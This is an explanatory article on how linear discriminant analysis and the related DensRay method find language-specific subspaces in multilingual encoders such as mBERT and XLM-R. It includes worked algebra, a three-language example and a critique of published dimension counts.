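# Finding language-specific subspaces in multilingual encoders with linear discriminant analysis

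## Multilingual encoders and the question of where they keep language

A multilingual encoder is a neural network that uses one set of weights to turn text in many languages into vectors, lists of numbers that other software can compare, search or classify. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a statistical method that Ronald Fisher published in 1936, finds the directions along which groups of points lie far apart relative to the spread inside each group. Since 2021 researchers have applied LDA to these encoders' vectors, grouping them by the language of the text, to find where the vectors encode language and how many dimensions it takes up.

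### From text to vectors

Most of these encoders follow the design that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector using the vectors of the tokens to its left and right, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Base-size models have twelve layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, so a sentence of twenty tokens yields 240 hidden states.

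Devlin and colleagues trained the network by selecting 15% of the tokens, masking most of them, and adjusting the weights until the network could predict the originals from the surrounding text. In decoder models, the kind used in chatbots, each token's vector draws only on the text to its left, which makes these models suitable for generating text.

Three encoders recur in the LDA literature. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, with a shared vocabulary of about 120,000 word pieces. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that its input has no language marker and that nothing in its training explicitly pushes translations towards similar vectors. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained XLM-R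 on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages, with a vocabulary of 250,000 pieces and again no language marker. Like mBERT, its base version has twelve layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers.

In *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained LaBSE first to predict masked words and then on pairs of translations. In the second stage, the network had to score each sentence's true translation above all the other sentences in the batch by a margin. LaBSE produces a single vector of 768 numbers per sentence and covers 109 languages. Of the three models, it is the most likely to have been trained to discard the language of its input.

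These models are old. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) explain in *mmBERT* that decoders have become more popular than encoders because encoders cannot generate text. Encoders remain the usual choice for classification and retrieval where speed matters. The same researchers judged XLM-R still the best massively multilingual encoder six years after its release, and built a successor covering more than 1,800 languages. Later encoders include the 35-language family that Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues (2026) present in *MrBERT*. Research on how encoders represent language has been slower to adopt newer models. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) still mainly studied mBERT and XLM-R in *Neither Here Nor There*.

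### A cloud of points

A hidden state of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same ideas apply in three dimensions.

Suppose a researcher runs ten thousand Finnish tokens and ten thousand Swahili tokens through an encoder and plots each hidden state after layer eight as a point in three-dimensional space. The researcher colours the Finnish points blue and the Swahili points red, but the encoder received only text. Imagine that the points form two clouds of similar size and shape, with the blue cloud directly above the red one.

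The centre of each swarm is its mean, the average position of its midges. For a language, this is the language mean. The covariance describes the swarm's shape, meaning how far the midges scatter in each direction and whether those further north also tend to be further east. A direction is an arrow of length one, such as one pointing straight up. Projecting a midge onto that arrow keeps only its height. Several directions together span a subspace. For example, north and east span the floor, and a midge's projection onto the floor is the spot directly beneath it.

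In this room, the Finnish and Swahili points mix across the floor but sit at different heights, so height distinguishes the languages and floor position doesn't. Height is therefore the language-specific subspace, with a single dimension, and the floor is available for whatever else the encoder records. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) shows a similar plot of real data from layer six of XLM-R, with one vertical axis that varies with language and two horizontal axes that vary with a token's position in the text.

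The projection of a hidden state x onto a direction w is wᵀx, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The mean μ is the sum of a language's hidden states divided by their count. The covariance Σ is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over those states, a 768 by 768 matrix, and wᵀΣw is their variance along w. Many studies work with sentences instead of tokens, and usually average each sentence's token vectors into one vector first.

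In a real encoder, each language's hidden states form a cluster, and these clusters differ in shape. The direction that separates two languages can be oblique to the other directions in which the states vary, and a hundred languages form thousands of pairs.

### Shared, yet still distinguishable

Researchers look for where multilingual encoders keep language because it is puzzling how well these models transfer a task from one language to another. Pires and colleagues trained mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and tested it on Hindi, which uses Devanagari. It labelled 91% of the Hindi words correctly, though it had seen no labelled words in that script. Transfer from English to Japanese was weaker, with 49% accuracy. But Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found mBERT competitive with the best published transfer methods on five tasks covering 39 languages.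 After task training in English alone, the larger version of XLM-R averaged 80.9% on a fifteen-language test of whether one sentence follows from another, 14.6 points above mBERT.

If the network had stored Urdu and Hindi in unrelated ways, a tagger trained on one could not have worked on the other. So the two languages must share some part of the representation.

Yet the vectors still contain information about the language of the input. Wu and Dredze trained a linear classifier, which only weighs and adds the numbers in a vector, to identify a text's language from mBERT's vectors. It was right about 96% of the time among 99 languages, at every layer they tried. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) reports 96.0% for mBERT and 95.0% for XLM-R on 73 languages, although neither encoder was trained to identify languages. fastText,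 a dedicated language identifier, reached 91.8% after training on the same data.

Pires and colleagues suggest that a network keeps language-specific information because filling in a missing word requires it, which makes sense, since a French sentence needs a French word. Libovický and colleagues attribute it to mBERT's second training task, judging whether two sentences follow one another, because neighbouring sentences nearly always share a language. This task can't be the main cause, because XLM-R was trained without it and scores only one point lower.

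Results for decoders are much the same. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained classifiers on sentence vectors from all sixteen layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small decoder from Meta. The average F1 score across about 200 languages stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 from the first layer to the last. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

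### Two early ways to take language out

Before using LDA, researchers tried other ways to split the vectors into a language part and a remainder. The simplest, a mean shift, adds the difference between two languages' mean vectors to the vectors of one language. It grew out of an experiment by Pires and colleagues, who averaged the difference between the two vectors in each of 5,000 English-German sentence pairs and added that average to every English vector. In all but the bottom layers, the nearest German vector was then the correct translation more than half the time.

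Libovický and colleagues assumed that a sentence vector is the sum of a language component, roughly constant within a language, and a meaning component. Averaging the vectors of many sentences in one language should cancel the meaning components and leave the language component, so they computed each language's mean and subtracted it from that language's vectors. Accuracy at identifying a sentence's language then fell from 96.0% to 85.3% for mBERT and from 95.0% to 84.6% for XLM-R. Accuracy at finding a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates, averaged over thirty language pairings, rose from 77.6% to 83.8% for mBERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% for XLM-R.

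The accuracy that remains after the means are subtracted, around 85%, is hard to interpret. The usual linear classifier relies on differences between class means, so if all the means in its training data coincide exactly, it can do no better than chance. This happened with older word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Their accuracy over 44 languages dropped from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance. For mBERT, it is more likely that the subtracted means did not quite match those of the vectors the classifier was trained on than that language survives in some subtler linear form. Libovický and colleagues also acknowledge that subtracting the right mean requires knowing the language beforehand, and that the subtraction itself can add language information.

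The mean of a language's hidden states seems to carry more than the language's identity. In *Cross-neutralising* (2020), subtracting this mean brought probes for the language's typological features down to chance. A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test for some piece of information, and typological features are general facts about a language's grammar, such as how it forms yes-or-no questions. But these facts are the same for every sentence in a language, so a probe can get them right just by recognising the language.

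Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, looked for directions instead of means. They trained a linear classifier to predict the language from mBERT's vectors, then used projection to remove the directions the classifier relied on. They trained a new classifier on what was left and removed the directions it used, too. They did this twenty times with fifteen languages. The removed directions together span a language subspace, and the remainder is everything orthogonal to it.

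To check the split, the researchers sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were languages, without using the language labels, and scored how well the clusters matched the languages from 0 to 100%. In mBERT's last layer the match was 80.5% for the original vectors, 90.4% inside the language subspace and 11.4% in the remainder.

They also tested how mBERT's predictions changed when they removed the language subspace from the hidden states and the output vocabulary vectors. Across some 6,000 tokens in English sentences, the share of English words among the model's fifty most likely candidates fell from 76.7% to 32.5%. For "mother", the Russian and Greek words for mother replaced candidates such as "father" and "native". The candidates' similarity in meaning to the original word barely fell, so the removal had not simply scrambled the vectors. The top candidate was still English 87%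 of the time, probably because the input contained the original word.

A set of means doesn't show which differences between languages are large relative to the scatter within a language, and twenty rounds of removal can take out as many as 300 of the 768 dimensions without showing how few would have been enough. *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings* (Liang, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) applies LDA to mBERT and XLM-R and describes both methods as forerunners. LDA takes both means and scatter into account and produces a ranked list of directions in one calculation.

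### Reading, arrangement and use

Asking where a multilingual encoder keeps language combines three questions that need different evidence: whether a researcher can identify the input's language from the hidden states, how the languages are positioned relative to one another in the representation space, and whether the model's output depends on that layout.

Testing a classifier on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it, shows whether language can be read from an encoder's representations, but not much about how those representations are arranged. The representations of two languages could lie far apart or overlap almost entirely, and with 768 numbers to weigh, a classifier might do well in either case. Mazumder and colleagues found mBERT better at matching English with Hindi sentences than at matching either with mixed Hindi-English text, yet English and Hindi form clearly separate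 clusters in their plots of the same model.

The distinction also helps explain a disagreement about decoders. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, and the average vectors of different languages became less similar with depth. *CLaS-Bench* concludes that language-specific information concentrates in the later layers. Martins and Dunn, whose best score came from the first layer, conclude that it is present throughout the model. The two studies used different models and languages, but they also relied on different quantities. The similarity between language vectors describes how the information is arranged, and a classifier can still identify the language easily in a layer where those vectors point in similar directions.

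*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) examines which language decoder models work in at their intermediate layers, and shows that two reasonable methods can give different answers on the same hidden states. One method compares each hidden state with the region that each language's hidden states occupy. Another passes the hidden state directly to the model's output layer and checks the language of the resulting words. The output method identified English far more often, especially in models with a moderate command of other languages.

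Use is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the model's output. Gonen and colleagues did this by deleting directions and counting English words. Chang and colleagues did it in XLM-R by moving hidden states from one language's mean to another's and checking which language the predicted words belonged to. An LDA plot involves no such intervention, since it is drawn from hidden states the model has already computed.

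## How the axes are computed

To compute the LDA axes, a researcher first chooses one layer, runs text in n languages through the encoder, keeps m hidden states from each language and labels each one with the language of its text. Liang and colleagues drew 10,000 random token vectors per language, from Wikipedia for mBERT and from a web corpus for XLM-R, and fitted separate axes at each layer. Chang and colleagues drew 4,000 per language for 88 of XLM-R's languages. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and the rest of the calculation is linear algebra on two matrices.

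### Two matrices and a ratio

The first matrix, the within-language covariance S_w, is the average of the n languages' covariances Σᵢ. The second describes how the language means μᵢ vary. If μ̄ is the average of the n language means, the between-language scatter is

S_b = (μ₁ − μ̄)(μ₁ − μ̄)ᵀ + (μ₂ − μ̄)(μ₂ − μ̄)ᵀ + … + (μₙ − μ̄)(μₙ − μ̄)ᵀ.

Some authors divide this sum by n or multiply it by m, which changes the size of the numbers below but not the axes.

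For a direction w, wᵀS_b w is large when the language means lie far apart along w, and wᵀS_w w is the variance of a typical language along w. LDA maximises the ratio of the two:

J(w) = wᵀS_b w / wᵀS_w w.

At the maximum the derivative of J is zero, which happens when

S_b w = λ S_w w, with λ = J(w).

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Its solutions are the directions that both matrices map to the same line, and λ is the ratio of the two resulting vectors. The solution with the largest λ is the first LDA axis. The second axis has the highest ratio among directions whose projections are uncorrelated, within languages, with projections on the first (w₁ᵀS_w w₂ = 0). Each later axis has the highest ratio among directions that meet this condition for all earlier axes.

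The n deviations μᵢ − μ̄ add up to zero, so at most n − 1 of them are independent, and every further solution has λ = 0. Four languages therefore give at most three axes in any model, which limits what counting the axes can reveal about how many dimensions language takes up.

With only two languages there is a single axis and a simple formula for it. S_b is then a multiple of (μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ, so S_b w points along μ₁ − μ₂ whatever w is, and the solution is

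w = S_w⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

*CLaS-Bench* applies this formula to decoder models, with 100,000 tokens of a target language in one class and an equal number from all the other languages in the second. Merging the other languages into one class makes the differences among them count as spread within a class. The axis for German, for example, is therefore not in general one of the axes that LDA would find if every language were its own class.

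### The same thing by whitening

An equivalent method is easier to picture. Let T be the symmetric matrix whose square is S_w⁻¹, often written S_w^(−1/2). Multiplying every hidden state by T whitens the space. The within-language covariance becomes T S_w T, which is the identity matrix, so a typical language has a variance of 1 in every direction.

After whitening, the denominator of J is the same for every direction of length one, and only the scatter of the means matters. Principal component analysis (PCA) solves exactly this problem. Given a set of points, it finds the direction along which they vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The algebra confirms the match. Putting w = Tu into S_b w = λ S_w w and multiplying both sides by T gives

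T S_b T u = λu,

and T S_b T is the scatter matrix of the whitened language means. So the LDA axes are the principal components u of the whitened means, carried back to the original coordinates by T.

scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a chapter in the user guide of a widely used Python library, describes the method in the same two steps. The recipe is also in current use outside text models. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, applied it to two systems that transcribe speech into phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, and to one that turns phonemes into speech. They centred the means of 16 languages, whitened them by the within-language covariance and kept all 15 remaining directions, under 2% of each model's hidden dimensions.

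Whitening also makes the result independent of the scale of each coordinate. Multiplying one of an encoder's 768 coordinates by ten would not change the LDA projections, because T would undo the scaling, but it would shift the principal components of the raw means towards that coordinate.

### Three languages on a plane

An invented example shows how much whitening can matter. Languages A, B and C have their means at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1). Within each language, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which moves the means to (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 5).

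| Pair | Distance between raw means | Distance after whitening | Errors of the best dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 15.9% |
| A and C | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.6% |
| B and C | 4.1 | 5.4 | 0.4% |

The error rates assume that the clouds are Gaussian and contain equal numbers of tokens. A and B are four times as far apart as A and C, but they are much harder to distinguish because their clouds are wide in the direction that separates them.

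The whitened means average (0.67, 1.67), and their scatter matrix has the rows (2.67, −3.33) and (−3.33, 16.67). Its eigenvalues are about 17.4 and 1.9. The first principal component is 13 degrees from the second coordinate axis. Mapping it back with T and rescaling it to length one gives (−0.02, 1.00), so the first LDA axis is almost parallel to the second coordinate axis and separates C from the others.

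PCA on the raw means gives a very different axis. The scatter matrix of the means has rows (10.67, −1.33) and (−1.33, 0.67), and its first principal component is (0.99, −0.13), within 8 degrees of the first coordinate axis. The means vary most in that direction, but J is only 2.8 there, compared with 17.4 along the LDA axis.

The two-language formula produces the same change in direction. The difference between the means of B and C is (−4, 1), which lies mostly along the first coordinate. Multiplying it by S_w⁻¹ gives (−1, 25), which lies almost entirely along the second.

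### Slanted axes and straight plots

The second LDA axis in this example, also scaled to length one, is (0.40, 0.91). It is only 25 degrees from the first. LDA axes are perpendicular in the whitened space, but T stretches some directions more than others, so they are generally not perpendicular in the original space.

Both axes point mainly along the second coordinate, but the second axis still captures what the first leaves out because the two coordinates differ in spread. Within a language, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, so its weight of 0.40 in the second axis contributes a variation of 0.81. The second coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so its weight of 0.91 contributes 0.18. The projection onto the second axis therefore varies mostly with the first coordinate. With 768 coordinates, too, a large weight in an LDA axis may belong to a coordinate that varies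 little, so a large weight alone doesn't mean that the coordinate accounts for much of the projection's variation.

Researchers can plot the hidden states in two dimensions in two ways. The first is to plot the scores w₁ᵀx and w₂ᵀx against each other, with each axis scaled so that the within-language variance of its scores is 1. This is the scaling scikit-learn returns, and the plot shows the whitened space, with distances in standard deviations. The second is to orthonormalise the axes before projecting, by subtracting from each axis after the first its components along the earlier axes and rescaling every axis to length one. Chang and colleagues did this for their plots of XLM-R so that the projection would not stretch or distort the hidden states.

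Orthonormalising preserves the space that the axes span, but it changes every axis after the first unless the axes were already perpendicular. In the example, the second axis changes from (0.40, 0.91) to (1.00, 0.02), and its scores become correlated with those on the first. A's nearest neighbour is B, two units away, in the plot of scores, but C, one unit away, in the orthonormalised plot. Two plots of the same fit can therefore show different languages as close, and a reader can't interpret the distances without knowing which kind of plot it is.

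### When LDA is also the best classifier

Fisher's ratio makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. LDA also has a second life as a classifier, and there the shape matters. The scikit-learn guide derives the classifier from a model in which each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share one covariance Σ. If language i accounts for a proportion pᵢ of the data, the log probability that hidden state x belongs to it is, up to a constant,

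−½(x − μᵢ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) + log pᵢ.

Multiplying out the brackets produces a term in xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the same for every language and drops out of the comparison, leaving an expression linear in x. Geometrically, the rule whitens the space and picks the language with the nearest mean, adjusting for how common each language is. When the assumptions hold and the means, covariance and proportions are correct, no other rule, linear or nonlinear, makes fewer errors on average. Keeping only the n − 1 axes doesn't change which language is chosen, because every other whitened direction adds the same amount to the squared distance from each mean.

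LDA's assumption that all languages share one covariance seems a fair approximation in XLM-R's middle layers. Chang and colleagues compared the covariances of 88 languages in pairs and expressed each difference as an equivalent rotation or rescaling of one language's cloud. From layer six to layer eleven, the average difference was equivalent to rotating the cloud by less than five degrees, or stretching and squeezing its axes by a factor below 1.6. The assumption that each cloud is Gaussian is harder to defend, because they also found that token positions in XLM-R trace out curves, rings and spirals, which a Gaussian cloud would not contain. LDA may still classify well on such data, but it is no longer guaranteed to be the best classifier.

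LDA cannot separate languages that differ only in covariance, because S_b contains only means and S_w averages the languages' covariances into one. Suppose two languages have the same mean, but along one direction the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 10. If both distributions are Gaussian, assigning every point more than about 2.2 from the centre along that direction to the second language, and the rest to the first, would be right about 90% of the time. LDA would find no axis, because S_b is zero.

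This can happen to some extent in real encoders. Chang and colleagues took XLM-R's hidden states for one language and set them to a second language's mean along directions in which the second language hardly varies. Adding this step to a mean shift produced more words of the second language than the mean shift alone, which suggests that the two languages differ partly in their spread. Quadratic discriminant analysis can use such differences because it fits a separate covariance to each class. But with 768 coordinates, each covariance has about 295,000 distinct entries to estimate, and the resulting boundaries are curved, so they don't reduce to a few axes a researcher can plot.

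### Sampling and software

The formulas above assume the same number of hidden states from every language. When the sample is uneven, scikit-learn's implementation, *discriminant_analysis.py*, by default weights both the covariances and the means by each class's share of the sample. This can reorder the axes. If C supplied only 1% of the tokens in the example and A and B split the rest, the first principal component of the whitened means would lie within four degrees of the first coordinate and separate A from B instead. Researchers can avoid this by sampling equally or setting equal weights by hand. Balance within a language matters too. Yanuka and colleagues took at most ten short frames from each recording, which keeps long recordings from dominating a language's mean.

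Eigenvalues from token vectors and sentence vectors are not comparable. Averaging twenty token vectors into one sentence vector leaves the language means roughly where they were but reduces the spread around them. If the twenty tokens varied independently, S_w would fall to a twentieth of its size and every λ would rise twentyfold, with no change in the encoder. Real tokens in a sentence share a topic, so S_w falls by less. It also falls unevenly, because averaging should largely remove differences between nouns and verbs but not differences in topic. The axes can therefore change direction as well.

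A sentence vector can be the average of all token vectors or the vector of a single marker token. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two at the first, middle and last layers of LaBSE and of Qwen-2.5, a decoder.

scikit-learn offers three solvers, but only two of them produce axes. The default, "svd", follows the whitening route. It divides each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation, applies a singular value decomposition (a standard factorisation that yields principal components) to the data after subtracting each class's mean, and then applies another to the whitened class means. It never forms the covariance matrix, and it discards directions with almost no variation within classes, where the ratio J would otherwise explode. The "eigen" solver computes the covariance and solves S_b w = λ S_w w directly. The third, "lsqr", only classifies.

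Both solvers that produce axes also return an "explained variance ratio", which is each axis's share of the scatter of the whitened means, not of the variance in the hidden states. In the three-language example, the first axis has a ratio of 90%, but less than 4% of the total variance lies along it.

When the sample is small for the number of coordinates, the estimate of S_w is poor and its inverse is worse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation* defines as a blend of the estimate with a perfectly round cloud. For d coordinates, the shrunk matrix is

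S_w(α) = (1 − α) S_w + α (tr S_w / d) I,

where tr S_w is the sum of the variances on the diagonal, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. Small variances grow and large ones shrink towards the average. Even a little shrinkage can matter when the variances are very unequal. In the example, α = 0.1 raises the second coordinate's variance from 0.04 to about 0.24, and the whitened distance from A to C drops from 5 to 2.05, the same as the distance from A to B.

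A researcher can set α by hand or calculate it from the data with Ledoit and Wolf's formula. In scikit-learn, this choice also changes the shrinkage target. If α is set by hand, scikit-learn shrinks the covariance towards equal variances, as in the formula above. The automatic setting first rescales every coordinate to unit variance, so the target keeps each coordinate's own variance and sets only the correlations to zero.

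Only the "eigen" solver offers both shrinkage and axes. It computes S_b by subtracting the shrunk within-class covariance from the total covariance, shrunk by the same α, so S_b includes a multiple of the identity. At α = 1, S_b is only this multiple of the identity, so all directions tie and the axes are arbitrary. If S_b were not shrunk, α = 1 would give the principal components of the raw class means.

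### DensRay, or LDA without whitening

Those components are also the output of DensRay, the method that Liang and colleagues ran alongside LDA. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, designed it for older word vectors, to find a direction that encodes a property such as positive or negative sentiment. It works on pairs of vectors. A good direction q is one along which vectors from different classes lie far apart and vectors from the same class lie close together, so DensRay maximises

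α≠ · (sum of (qᵀd)² over pairs from different classes) − α₌ · (sum of (qᵀd)² over pairs from the same class),

where d is the difference between the two vectors in a pair, q has length one and the two α's are weights. The expression equals qᵀMq for a symmetric matrix M, so the best q is M's leading eigenvector, and the next eigenvectors supply further axes. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen perpendicular, so DensRay's axes need no orthonormalising.

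An earlier method, Densifier, used unsquared distances and required gradual optimisation to find the answer. Dufter and Schütze found that DensRay and Densifier predicted the sentiment or concreteness of unseen words almost equally well, with average rank correlations of 0.581 and 0.580, but Densifier's training was sometimes unstable. A linear support vector machine, an ordinary classifier, did better than both at 0.618.

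Nothing in the pairwise formula looks like LDA, but the connection appears once the sums are worked out. Take n languages with m hidden states each, and let the weights turn both sums into averages, as Dufter and Schütze suggest. For two random states of the same language i, the average of ddᵀ is 2Σᵢ, which comes to 2S_w when averaged over languages. For states from two different languages i and j, it is

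Σᵢ + Σⱼ + (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ.

Averaged over all pairs of languages, the two covariances again come to 2S_w. Subtracting the same-language average cancels them and leaves only the average of (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ, which equals 2S_b/(n − 1). Liang and colleagues reach the same matrix in their appendix, multiplied by m² because they add up token pairs instead of averaging them:

M = 2m²/(n − 1) · (A₁ − A₂/n).

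Here A₁ = Σᵢ μᵢμᵢᵀ and A₂ = (Σᵢ μᵢ)(Σᵢ μᵢ)ᵀ, with the sums taken over the languages. The bracketed expression is S_b written out, so with equal class sizes and these weights, DensRay is PCA on the raw language means, or LDA without the whitening. In the three-language example, its first axis would be (0.99, −0.13), along which languages A and B overlap heavily.

LDA differs from DensRay in that it also uses the within-class scatter matrix, S_w. Liang and colleagues instead say that DensRay uses only the mean of each language, while LDA also uses the mean of the whole space. But the term A₂/n in their formula brings the mean of the whole space into DensRay as well.

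They also state that the rank of M (its number of independent directions) is at most n + 1, which they get by adding the maximum rank of A₁, n, to the rank of A₂, 1. The bound is correct but loose. M is a multiple of S_b, and the deviations from the overall mean add up to zero, so the rank of M can't exceed n − 1, the same limit as for LDA. For the special case of two languages, they find a rank of 1, which matches this limit, whereas n + 1 would allow 3.

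The cancellation depends on the weights. Dufter and Schütze weighted both sums equally in their word experiments, which does little harm when there are two classes of similar size. But n equally large languages have n − 1 times as many pairs across languages as within them, so equal weights would make M proportional to (n − 2)S_w + S_b. With a hundred languages, the within-language covariance would have a coefficient of 98, and the leading axes would mostly reflect variation found within every language.

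DensRay never inverts S_w, so poorly estimated small variances can't distort its axes. Liang and colleagues found similar trends with DensRay and LDA. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of memorisation in multilingual decoder and encoder-decoder models, uses a closely related method that centres the language means and keeps their leading singular directions, also without whitening. The method then makes the component shared by all the languages perpendicular to the language-specific subspace.

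## How many dimensions language takes up

Liang and colleagues set out to measure how many of a hidden state's 768 dimensions language takes up. They computed DensRay and LDA axes for the 104 languages of mBERT and the 100 of XLM-R, kept only some of the axes, and tested how much language information was left.

### Identification, typology and families

They used three tests. For language identification, they picked random pairs of languages, trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to tell each pair apart, and averaged the accuracy. For typology, they trained classifiers to predict 192 grammatical features listed in WALS, the World Atlas of Language Structures. For language similarity, they grouped each language's mean vector by hierarchical clustering, which needs no training, and scored how well the clusters matched the language families. They used 8,000 token vectors for training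 and 2,000 for evaluation, and averaged five runs.

To find how many axes carried language information, they went down the ranking ten axes at a time and compared each block with ten random directions. In mBERT's last layer, the blocks stopped outperforming the random directions after about 100 axes for language identification, 70 for typology and 30 for language families.

Language identification needs the most axes because every pair of languages must differ on at least one. A typology classifier doesn't have to separate languages that share a feature, and family clusters depend on even broader differences. Clustering also got worse as the number of axes grew, because the clustering method treats all axes alike, while a classifier can learn to ignore unhelpful ones.

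Lower layers did better on identification and typology, although identification improved again near the top. Liang and colleagues used a single axis to compare identification across layers, because the layers look more alike when the classifier has more axes. Their identification result therefore shows how well one axis separates languages at each layer. This is compatible with the findings of Martins and Dunn, whose classifiers did about equally well at every layer of a decoder when given whole sentence vectors. They suggest that every layer expresses language, but some more strongly than others.

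### Tagging without the language axes

If the top axes mainly encode language identity, removing them should do little harm to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on mBERT's vectors to label parts of speech and to recognise names of people, places and organisations, and measured how well these classifiers transferred across languages. Dropping the first 100 axes barely lowered the scores. After that, scores fell almost in proportion to the number of axes dropped.

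This fits the idea that the top axes hold little information needed for tagging. But the remaining 668 dimensions might be enough for tagging no matter which 100 were removed. Removing 100 random directions would be a useful comparison.

They also tried to protect the language axes during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an encoder to a task. Fine-tuning on one language may damage what the encoder has learned about the others. They therefore added a penalty for moving hidden states along the DensRay axes:

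α‖W(EQ − ÊQ)‖,

where E holds the original hidden states, Ê holds the current ones, Q projects onto the axes, W weights each axis by its share of the explained variance, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They used 105 axes, which equals their loose bound of n + 1, but the weights should make the surplus two harmless.

The gains from protecting the language axes were small. With fine-tuning on English alone, the average F1 score on other languages rose from 71.0 to 71.3 for parts of speech and from 61.2 to 61.5 for names. With fine-tuning on English, German and Chinese, it rose from 72.1 to 72.6 for parts of speech but fell from 67.4 to 66.7 for names. Differences this small can arise from chance variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that the protection helps transfer.

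### A ceiling that belongs to the method

Liang and colleagues conclude that the dimensionality of the language-specific subspace depends on the task, with an upper bound roughly equal to the number of languages. Their figure of 100 for mBERT may reflect how many languages they sampled rather than the model itself, because neither of their methods could have given a much larger figure. A sample of n languages yields at most n − 1 axes, which is 103 for their mBERT sample and 99 for XLM-R. With only twenty languages, they could have found at most 19 axes in the same encoder. Chang and colleagues sampled 88 languages from XLM-R and so could obtain at most 87 axes, twelve fewer than Liang and colleagues could from the same model.

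The ceiling also explains a result that seems to confirm the dimension count. Liang and colleagues compared identification accuracy using the first x axes, the next x axes and x random directions. Accuracy with the next x axes rose at first, then fell to the level of random directions at about x = 100. They take this as a sign that up to 100 dimensions contain all the language-specific information, and note that it matches the upper bound they proved.

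In mBERT, however, the language means in the fitting data can differ along only three of the second hundred directions. The other 97 are filler with an eigenvalue of zero, whereas random directions pick up part of the differences between the means. The two curves therefore had to meet by about this point, regardless of how the encoder arranges its languages. "All" also overstates what the axes contain, because LDA and DensRay both miss differences in covariance.

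Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound comes with their methods, but much of their evidence holds despite it. The bound keeps the count from rising above 103, but nothing in the method forces the count to get that high. If the languages had differed along only twenty directions, the blocks after the twentieth axis would have done no better than random ones. Instead, the blocks did better than random ones almost up to the limit. This suggests that the means of these 104 languages spread over about 100 dimensions, and leaves open how many a larger sample would fill. It also supports their point that some earlier work was wrong to assume a one-dimensional language subspace. The figures of 70 and 30 are well below the limit, so they can't be a result of it.

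How fast accuracy rises as axes are added is informative for the same reason. A single axis puts all 104 means on one line, where distant languages are easy to tell apart and neighbours overlap. Each further axis can separate some of the pairs that still overlap. If ten axes separate nearly every pair in one encoder, while accuracy in another climbs slowly to the hundredth axis, the two encoders arrange their languages very differently even though they have the same ceiling.

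Liang and colleagues computed DensRay axes for ten Austronesian languages and for ten Italic ones, the group that includes Latin and its descendants. In both families, the advantage over random directions ran out after fewer axes than it did for randomly chosen languages. The means of any ten languages span at most nine dimensions, so this limit can't explain the difference if the sets are equally large. More likely, some of the eigenvalues are very small because the languages hardly differ along those axes. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the difference to a lower matrix rank, but ten means that differ only slightly will still usually span nine dimensions.

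### Could the count come out lower?

A count near n − 1 can be informative because a workable encoder doesn't have to produce one. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, prove that far fewer dimensions can be enough. They require that similarities between meanings have the same order in every language, that a translation always be closer than any text with a different meaning, and that no two vectors be too close to tell apart. The minimum number of dimensions needed to meet these conditions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

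The construction joins a meaning vector and a language vector. A language's vector is the same for every meaning. For the conditions to hold, the language vectors must be similar enough to keep translations together but different enough to tell apart. With realistic settings, the cosine similarity between any two language vectors must be between 0.9 and 0.99, where 1 means they point the same way.

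Bafna and colleagues show that 7,000 such vectors fit into 30 dimensions. They give every vector the same large first coordinate, which keeps the vectors similar, and choose each vector's direction in the other 29 dimensions at random. The chance that a given pair falls outside the permitted range is about 3.3 in 100 million. There are about 24.5 million pairs, so the chance that at least one falls outside the range is at most 0.82. Since this is below 1, some choice of directions must work for every pair.

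In such a space, the language means would vary along only 29 directions, because the first coordinate never changes. The between-language scatter matrix for 7,000 languages would therefore have rank 29, far below the ceiling of 6,999. An encoder need not reach the ceiling, and experiments are needed to show whether real encoders come close to it.

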